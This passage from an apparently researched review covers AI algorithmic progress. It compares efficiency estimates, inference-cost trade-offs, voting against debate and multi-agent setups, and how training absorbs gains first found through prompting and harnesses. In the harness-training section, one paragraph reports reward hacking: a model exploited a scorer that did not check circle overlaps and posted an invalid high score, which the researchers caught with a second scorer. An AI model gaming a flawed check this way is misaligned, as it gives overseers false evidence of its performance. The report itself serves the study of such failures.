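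The compute needed to reach a score of 30, for example, fell about 17-fold a year between December 2024 and September 2025. The median across all score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. But the rate ranged from about twofold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at a score of 45, and most lines had fewer than eight models.

One critic replied that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the decline. Without them the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The other objections stood: newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for every answer. The author expected about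 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

Matching existing scores is easier than beating them, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one. The compute used to train the stronger model is then not counted. A 16-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to match old scores therefore does not mean that the best models improve as if their compute had grown 16-fold each year.

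### Estimates from 2026

The newer estimates mostly concern training. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest data and design reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give. Patel and Han expect that their small models missed some of the gains that matter at larger scale. They tested only pre-training, on fairly easy benchmarks, and note that many of the last two years' gains came from reinforcement learning.

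*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, also casts doubt on the higher rates. It estimates that improvements to the core training method since 2018, excluding the transformer, add up to less than a tenfold gain. It describes tools and long reasoning as important changes that can't properly be expressed as efficiency gains.

Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI estimates a higher rate because it covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pre-training. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The switch to reasoning models alone was worth roughly a factor of 10 on some benchmarks.

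These rates differ partly because they count different things.

| Source | Size of the gain | What it counts | Prompting and harness gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, compute growth | 5× a year | training compute only | left out |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× a year | pre-training methods and data | left out |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1× a year | pre-training methods | left out |
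| Patel and Han | 1.57× a year | pre-training methods and data | left out |
| MIRI, catching up | 16× to 60× a year | all training | only once trained into a model or used in the benchmark tests |
| Epoch AI, best guess | about 10× a year | all training | only once trained into a model or used in the benchmark tests |
| Davidson and colleagues | usually above 5×, once per method | prompts, harnesses and light training | included |

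None of the yearly rates separately measures the gains from using fixed models better, so we can't reliably say what share of AI progress came from those gains. Adding the figure from Davidson and colleagues to either of the two broadest rates could also count the same improvement twice, once when it came from a prompt and again when it was trained into a model.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 estimates for prompts and harnesses on current models. The nearest recent figure is in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems direct research experiments. A harness designed to make Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer made its research 1.38 times as compute-efficient as it was at the model's highest effort setting. The gain was worth about 1.4 months of progress on the test's own trend, and the harness raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval for the multiplier, from 0.86 to 2.18,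 includes no gain. The multiplier also describes the efficiency of the research Opus carried out, not the compute Anthropic would need to train a better model.

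## Inference compute as the hidden cost

A compute-equivalent gain leaves out what a method costs each time someone uses it. Some methods that need little or no training make each answer up to about 100 times as expensive, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

### When training a larger model is cheaper

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and answers a query for one cent. Its developer wants better answers and has two options that would improve them equally. One is a method that needs no training but makes each query 100 times as expensive, such as a vote of 100 answers. The other is to train a model with ten times the compute, for $1 billion. A developer who divides that compute evenly between size and data gets a model with √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters, so each query costs about 3.2 cents. For Q queries, the total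 costs are:

- Method: $100 million + $1.00 × Q
- Larger model: $1 billion + $0.032 × Q

The two are equal when Q is $900 million / $0.968, or about 930 million queries. Beyond that, the larger model is cheaper. If the developer has already paid for the first model, the break-even point rises to about 1.03 billion.

A researcher with 500 questions would pay $500 for the method and would not consider the larger model. But a popular service that generated 100 billion tokens a day, the old figure for OpenAI that Epoch AI used, would pass 930 million queries in just over nine days at 1,000 tokens per answer.

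More generally, let T be the cost of the original training, c the cost of a plain query, k the increase in training compute and m the increase in cost per query from the method. The break-even point is

Q = (k − 1) × T / (c × (m − √k)).

If m is smaller than √k, the larger model never becomes cheaper, however many people use it. SWE-agent's interface, for example, raised the average cost of a solved issue by only 14%. Good tools and clear prompts often keep m below √k, but voting and search usually do not.

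### Trading training compute for inference compute

The example assumes that 100 times as much inference compute is worth ten times as much training compute. Published estimates are mostly somewhat more favourable to inference. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that a developer could cut training compute roughly tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on their work and says that a tenfold increase in inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. If a tenfold increase were enough in the example, the break-even point would rise from 930 million queries to about 13 billion.

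In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the rule against recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 10 times more training compute is equivalent to about 25 times more inference compute, though these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The models also come from different developers and differ in much more than training compute.

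Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*. How well the substitution works also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on a customer-service benchmark.

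Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, ran a more direct test. They compared a PaLM 2 model that used extra inference compute with a model about 14 times its size that answered each question once. For a fair comparison, both had to use the same total compute over their lifetimes. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by

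M + 3 × (M − 1) / R,

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it saw in pre-training. The 3 appears because training takes about three times as many operations per token as use. With M = 14, the three cases they studied work out as follows.

| Tokens in use per pre-training token (R) | Inference compute allowed, as a multiple of plain use |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
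| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

On easy and medium mathematics problems, a smaller model with extra inference compute usually did better than a larger model when the models would generate few tokens in use. The larger model was usually better with heavy use or on hard problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little.

Some details favour the smaller model. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned it to revise its answers, or gave it a trained verifier, because prompting alone had not produced useful revisions. They also chose the best strategy for each level of difficulty but did not count the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty. The larger model might also have gained a lot from a few extra attempts.

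### Why steady gains need exponential spending

Within the useful range, the score S often rises with inference compute C roughly as

S = a + b × log₁₀ C,

so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. Suppose a system answers 20% of questions correctly at $1 each and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase. It reaches 30% at $10, 40% at $100 and 80% at $1 million. On a chart whose cost axis is logarithmic, these points form a straight line, because the axis gives the step from $1 to $10 as much space as the step from $100,000 to $1 million. On an ordinary axis, the curve would be almost flat after the first few points.

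Forethought's essay on such charts uses OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, as an example. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle on the ARC-AGI benchmark, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. That setting used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low setting of its predecessor, o1. Because OpenAI never tested the two at the same cost, and had fine-tuned o3 for the benchmark, the higher score was weak evidence of how much better the model was. A curve that rises faster or levels off at a higher score would be more convincing.

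Ruiloba Portilla found that the curves level off among the best models in every half-year period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before reaching the plateau. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort even lowered agents' accuracy in most of their comparisons. A more expensive model did not always help either. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

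### Prompting strategies at equal cost

Many prompting strategies make a model write several times as much text. As with harness search, a fair test compares them with a simple method that uses the same number of tokens, such as a vote over several independent answers.

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) compared seven strategies, limiting each to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. The strategies included Reflexion and debate, in which several copies of a model read and respond to each other's answers. Voting usually did best. On HotPotQA, ordinary voting was only about as good as the other strategies, and voting over answers that began with a plan did better.

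The debate results suggest why other methods generally did not beat voting when given the same inference compute. With six agents, the first round of debate is the same as a vote of six answers, so the two methods scored the same at that point. In later rounds the agents read each other's answers and became more alike, so a wrong answer could spread through the group, while voting kept adding independent answers. The major exception was Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 in the Game of 24, which beat voting by a wide margin with equal compute. With GPT-3.5, the tree search did worse than voting.

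These results had no error bars and used only 100 questions per dataset. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the test on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, using small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each method, Mirzaei counted every token the model wrote and looked up how well voting would have done with the same number of tokens.

The smallest model's results show how misleading the usual comparison can be. On GSM8K, it scored 72.0% with one chain of thought and 74.0% with a debate. But the debate used 2,539 tokens per question instead of 292, and a vote with that many tokens would have scored 79.2%. Self-Refine, which has the model criticise and rewrite its answer three times, scored the same 72.0% as a single chain while writing six times as much.

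At equal inference compute, no method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. With 150 questions, though, the test would usually miss a difference smaller than 5 or 6 points. In all ten losses, the model judged or rewrote its own work. Mirzaei then tested judging alone by giving the model eight of its own answers and asking it to pick the best. The table compares its choice with the most common of the eight.

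| Model size and benchmark | Model picks the answer (%) | Most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The disadvantage nearly disappears at 7 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much stronger models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost 5 points on Terminal-Bench, where simple voting is not possible, by choosing among its own attempts. Rewriting did not improve with size in the same way, and Self-Refine still trailed voting by 3.6 and 6.3 points with the 7-billion-parameter model.

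Simple methods can also stop improving as the budget grows, according to *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), which found that more elaborate strategies can pass that ceiling. The paper tested only a few models and datasets, but together with the Tree of Thoughts result, it suggests that structure is most useful when plain sampling has stopped improving and the model is good enough to judge partial work.

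### One agent or many

The same problem is larger with teams of agents. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about 4 times, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times, as many tokens as a chat.

In a debate, most of the extra cost comes from reading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate in which each of K agents reads the others' latest messages over T rounds:

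K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r.

If the prompt and the model's output each make up half the tokens used for a single answer, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 independent answers. Comparing the debate with one answer, or even five, therefore favours the debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies of teams of agents. In 123 cases a team beat a single answer, but in 53 of these it did not beat several sampled answers. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used only the answers from the debate's first round, so the discussion that followed used more compute and made the result worse.

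Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an explanation from information theory. Let C be everything a single agent knows, Y the right answer and M the messages that a team would make from C. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than its source, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In principle, then, one agent that sees everything can do at least as well as a team that passes messages. The argument assumes that the agent uses its whole context well. When the context is very long or full of distractions, a team that divides and filters the material may do better.

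Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, and gave each team the same total budget of reasoning tokens as a single agent. At all but the smallest budget, which allowed almost no reasoning, the single agent scored best or was statistically tied with the best. Equal budgets did not always produce equal amounts of reasoning. A single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to stop reasoning well before the limit, while a team's several calls produced more reasoning in total. This may explain why, with a nominal limit of 500 tokens, Gemini scored 66.0% on one benchmark as a sequential team and 60.0% as a single agent.

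Teams of agents can do much better than a single agent when the work divides naturally. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure with matched compute. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. Adding agents also tended to lower the score when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. These are only tendencies, since the statistical model behind them explains 37% of the variation in scores.

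With more recent models, a team may mainly save time. *RoboTeam* (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to control groups of robot arms. A single agent and three kinds of team each completed between 27 and 29 tasks, but the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on the typical task and generally used more tokens. Within six hours, the teams completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent completed 14. Where teams had no such time advantage, the extra cost brought little benefit. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team cost 1.79 times as much as a single agent and scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

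### How much of the gain from reasoning models recurs as a cost

Reasoning models brought the largest recent increase in inference compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to separate what their training added from what their longer answers added in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point:

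1. Plot the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it writes, on a logarithmic axis, and draw a line through the points.
2. Find the score on that line at the number of tokens the older model writes. The difference between this and the older model's score is the gain from training at equal cost.
3. Attribute the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning (%) |
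|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92 |

On MATH, the longer reasoning took up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord concludes that most of the gain comes with a cost that users pay again for every answer. The third row may exaggerate this, because scores cannot stay on a straight line near 0% or 100%. Ord also had data for only one pair of models.

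The table measures how much of the improvement disappears if the user will pay only for a short answer. The percentages do not mean that training was responsible for only 8% to 37% of the improvement, because most of the gain needed both the training and the extra tokens. Training taught the model to make good use of long reasoning, as Ord says, and the older model would probably have gained much less from 30 times as many tokens.

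Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that rising costs can have two causes. A model may use more compute for the same task, or it may take on larger tasks that a person would also charge more to do. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does an hour's work for $5. If a newer model does ten hours' work for $50, it still costs 5% of what the person would charge. If it spends $50 on the one-hour task, it costs 50%, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive than the person. Redwood Research therefore proposes measuring inference cost as a fraction of human cost. It suspects that most progress during 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at the same low fraction, but its charts illustrate this with invented data.

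Ord's calculation still holds despite the reply, because each of his comparisons used the same tasks for both models. Sonnet 3.7 wrote up to 30 times as much to solve the same mathematics problems. But the reply does weaken the further conclusion that progress as a whole must become unaffordable. Thirty times a tiny cost may still be far less than a person's wage, and a model that works ten times as long on a task ten times as large has not become less efficient. A reader of the Redwood post suggested checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

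### Falling prices

Inference also gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in those eight months. The causes include better chips, more efficient software, smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, and models that reason more concisely.

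Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell faster, at a median rate of 73-fold a year. That estimate depends heavily on how the rates are averaged and which score levels are included. A weighted average gave 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one score level that the very expensive o1 had distorted. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

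These rates determine how long a result such as o3's $3,000 puzzles stays expensive. A thousandfold drop in cost takes about five years if costs fall fourfold a year, as Forethought assumed in January 2025, but three years at tenfold and less than two at 73-fold. The high cost of a new ability is therefore often temporary, though it can persist at the frontier, where developers spend the savings on harder tasks.

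However, cheaper tokens do not make a wasteful method efficient. A vote of 100 answers costs about 100 times as much as one answer, whatever the price of a token. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of training cost to query cost, so if both fall tenfold, the larger model still becomes cheaper after 930 million queries. If only the query cost falls, to a tenth of a cent, the break-even point rises to 9.3 billion queries.

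The supply of chips also limits how much inference compute a company can use. A company that adopts a method that uses 100 times the inference compute per query can serve only a hundredth as many queries on the same hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity. Even at 4.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

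### Two expensive results from 2026

High inference costs matter much less when a result has to be found only once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview worked with one researcher to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that can resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, which is far too much for an ordinary query but small for a flaw that experts had missed in two years of review.

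OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, was a much larger effort. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, as Live Science reported in September 2026. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. At an assumed $10 per agent-hour, the run would have cost $8.8 million. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method.)

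Both efforts used new models, so neither shows what the same spending would have achieved with an older one. They show that developers will pay for very large amounts of inference when the answer is valuable enough and they can check it. Once someone has found an attack or a proof, other people can use it without repeating the search, so the inference cost of finding it is closer to a one-time research expense than to the cost of running a service.

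### What it costs to test a harness

The same growth in inference has made it more expensive to discover new methods. Testing a chain-of-thought prompt on all of GSM8K took about 1.3 million tokens, while the 21,730 agent runs by Kapoor and colleagues took more than 2.5 billion. Those runs cost about $40,000 in total, and each one cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens on average. A team can also pay for runs and get no usable result, as Kapoor and colleagues did with a customer-service harness that they later had to drop.

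A reliable answer about a small improvement needs many runs. If two harnesses get different results on 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference needs about

0.13 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,130 tasks,

where 2.8 is the standard multiplier for that chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Running both harnesses once on every task takes about 2,260 runs. At $1.84 each, the comparison costs about $4,200. At $200 each, the price of the six-hour session in which Anthropic's harness built a video game program, it costs about $450,000. If only one idea in ten works, finding a successful one costs ten times as much.

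Running these systems can also take a long time. In *RoboTeam*, one system spent 258 hours on the tasks, including 120 hours on five that reached the 24-hour limit. Researchers can run tasks in parallel to save time. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to reduce evaluations from weeks to hours, but they first had to build the software to do it.

These experiments are still small compared with training. On a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2.5 billion tokens take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/40,000 of the compute used to pre-train it. A leading AI company could run hundreds of such studies for about 1% of the compute it used to train one model. For a university group, a single study of long agent runs can cost more than a researcher's annual salary. In 2022, by contrast, testing a prompt on MultiArith word problems cost little enough for Kojima and colleagues to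 compare sixteen phrases.

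## How training takes over what prompting and harnesses discovered

When a prompt or harness raises a fixed model's scores, a developer can train the next model to behave the same way without it. The developer runs a model with the prompt or harness on many tasks, keeps the successful attempts, and trains the next model on them. The new model behaves as if it had the prompt, so adding the prompt gains little. Chain-of-thought prompting went through this cycle within a few years.

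### From a prompt to training data

About two months after Wei and colleagues published their chain-of-thought exemplars, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used similar ones to produce training data. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a handful of worked examples, and thousands of questions that had known answers but no written reasoning. Each round went as follows:

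1. GPT-J reads the worked examples and writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program discards the attempts with wrong answers.
3. For each question GPT-J got wrong, it tries again with the right answer in the prompt as a hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the reasoning that led to right answers, leaving out the hints.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round.

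Without the third step, the model learns nothing from questions it cannot yet solve, and progress stops once it solves no new ones. On CommonsenseQA, the final model scored 72.5%, almost the same as the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned to answer directly. In a test of addition, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

The method only works if the model already succeeds sometimes. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic. A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning, since guessing gets a fifth of five-option questions right. Raising the temperature to collect more successes increased the share of right answers that came with bad reasoning.

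### Rewarding right answers

OpenAI's o1, which appeared in a preview version in September 2024, was among the first models to learn reasoning through reinforcement learning on a large scale. OpenAI kept the details private, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar model's training in full. DeepSeek began with a base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training, and trained a version called R1-Zero without any examples of human reasoning. One training step works like this:

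1. The program takes 32 questions with checkable answers and puts each into a template that asks for reasoning first and then an answer.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, 512 in all.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward r for a correct answer, or for code that passes its tests, and a further reward for following the format.
4. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question, by calculating an advantage

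A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

5. The training algorithm makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative one less probable. It limits how far each update can go.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, it has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%.

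Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the program rewarded only the answer and the format. Some of its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples and more reinforcement learning.

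Some earlier methods still help after training. Voting over several answers, for example, raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. But few-shot examples consistently made R1 worse, so DeepSeek advises users to state the problem directly.

### Medprompt and o1-preview

Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers developed for GPT-4 in 2023, is one of the most elaborate prompting methods that a trained model has outperformed. For each medical question, it searches a database for similar solved questions and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. The researchers had discarded reasoning that led to wrong answers, as in STaR. GPT-4 then answers the question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer.

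*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with asking o1-preview a plain question. MedQA contains questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The Japanese exam took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its answers.

| Model and prompt | MedQA (%) | Japanese licensing exam, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
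| GPT-4, plain question | 78.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 84.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| o1-preview, plain question | 96.0 | 98.2 |

Asking o1-preview the plain question also cost less than running Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo. Medprompt still scored higher on one of the other benchmarks, which tests clinical knowledge, with 95.8% to o1-preview's 93.6%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training a model to reason, because o1-preview was newer and may have been better in other ways. GPT-4o, which had no such training, had already achieved about half of the gain that Medprompt gave GPT-4 on MedQA.

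Nori and colleagues also tested Medprompt's parts separately on o1-preview. Few-shot examples lowered its average score, and OpenAI advised against asking the model to think step by step. Voting still helped on every benchmark. Asking the model to reason for longer also helped, so a prompt could still control how much the model used the skill it had learned in training.

### Training inside a harness

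Developers can train a model to use a harness in much the same way. Each attempt is then a whole session of commands and tool results, and the reward depends on whether the finished work passes its tests. For example, OpenAI trains its Codex models for its Codex harness.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and improved its harness at the same time, using the same training algorithm as DeepSeek. During an attempt, the model could edit its own prompt, memory and search tools before submitting a solution. Edits earned reward only through the solution that followed. After each phase of training, a program tested the promising edits and kept the best. On a task that matches descriptions of symptoms to diseases, the small model did as well as a 120-billion-parameter model with a harness that Claude Code had designed.

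To see whether the training mattered, they also ran a version with fixed weights on the problem of placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The score levelled off with fixed weights but kept improving with training. Although this is only one problem, the result suggests that the harness edits alone did not produce the whole gain.

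Training can also teach a model to exploit a faulty harness. In a related problem of packing circles into a square, the scoring program did not at first check whether circles overlapped or crossed the boundary. The model scored 35.5 with an invalid solution, while the best valid packings score about 2.6. Luo and colleagues had a second, accurate scorer that the model could not edit, and they used it to detect the fault and have the model repair the first scorer.

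### Removing parts that a newer model does not need

Anthropic's harness for building web applications had to restart sessions with an empty context when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude Opus 4.5, the restarts became unnecessary, or "dead weight" in Anthropic's words.

The company's engineer also tried to simplify the rest of the harness. He first removed many parts at once, but the results got worse and he could not tell which parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out while he was doing this, which gave him a further reason to simplify. Anthropic describes what he changed and what he kept:

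- He dropped the sprints, which had made the generator build one feature at a time. Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours without them.
- He kept the planner, because without it the generator started building at once and produced a program with fewer features.
- He had the evaluator check the work at the end of the run instead of after each sprint. It was an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still found faults in harder ones.

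These are one engineer's judgements from a few projects. Part of a harness can also become unnecessary without anyone training a model to imitate it. Opus 4.6 was better at planning and at finding details in long texts, and either improvement would make sprints less useful.

### Whether the training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. The Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues for the second view. Developers once fine-tuned models on millions of worked mathematics problems, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems gave better results. This is less surprising if pre-training had already taught the model most of the mathematics than if the model had to learn it from those few thousand problems.

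Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, a base model should catch up with its trained version as the number of attempts grows. The table shows one experiment, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on competition mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

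| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the pass@1 score but lowered coverage by 5 points. Base models overtook trained ones in the same way on other mathematics benchmarks, on programming and on problems that include images. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

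The researchers also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. It was about as high as for the likelier of the base model's own solutions. This suggests that training had mostly made some of the base model's existing lines of reasoning more frequent, though two problems are a small sample.

With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Methods that work on a strong model can therefore give a weaker model new abilities if the weaker model trains on the results.

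Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that many of the base model's successes are lucky guesses. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

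They also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the same chance for unsound reasoning. The average advantage of an attempt with sound reasoning is then

(1 − s) × (a − b) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If s is 20%, a is 90% and b is 30%, sound attempts have an average advantage of 0.97 and unsound ones −0.24, so training makes sound reasoning more frequent. This does not settle whether the reasoning is new, because the model has to produce some sound attempts before training can reward them.

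Lucky guesses cannot account for all of the earlier results. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by guessing. However, they had only a handful of cases to check among the hardest AIME problems. The judge that Wen and colleagues used could also have favoured the style of trained models.

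The kind and amount of training probably matter too. Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead at up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that presenting problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The models in the 2025 study had at most 32 billion parameters and mostly answered in one turn, without tools or feedback. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. In one of their tests, training with 32 attempts per question instead of 8 improved coverage slightly, but the base model still did better.

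### Getting similar results by sampling

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model produce its more likely solutions even more often, a sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α and sampling answers in proportion to the result.

A low temperature does something similar one token at a time, but with different results. Suppose an answer can begin with step A, which has one continuation, or step B, which has two. The answer through A has a probability of 40%, and each of the two through B has 30%. With α = 4, the chance of choosing A is

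0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 61%.

At the equivalent temperature of 1/4, the software compares only the probabilities of the first steps, 40% and 60%, and chooses A 16% of the time. The new method therefore favours a step that leads to one strong answer over a step that leads to several weaker ones.

There are far too many possible answers to calculate these probabilities directly, so the program approximates them:

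1. The model extends its answer by a block of tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program always keeps the new version if the model finds it more probable than the old one. If the new version is less probable, the program keeps it with probability (p_new / p_old)^(α − 1), assuming that the model rewrote it by ordinary sampling.
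4. After several rewrites, the model adds the next block.

With α = 4, a version half as probable as the old one has a one-in-eight chance of replacing it. Karan and Du report that this sampling method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems like those in the training data, and beat it on HumanEval's programming problems. Its answers were also more varied than the trained model's, so coverage over many attempts was higher.

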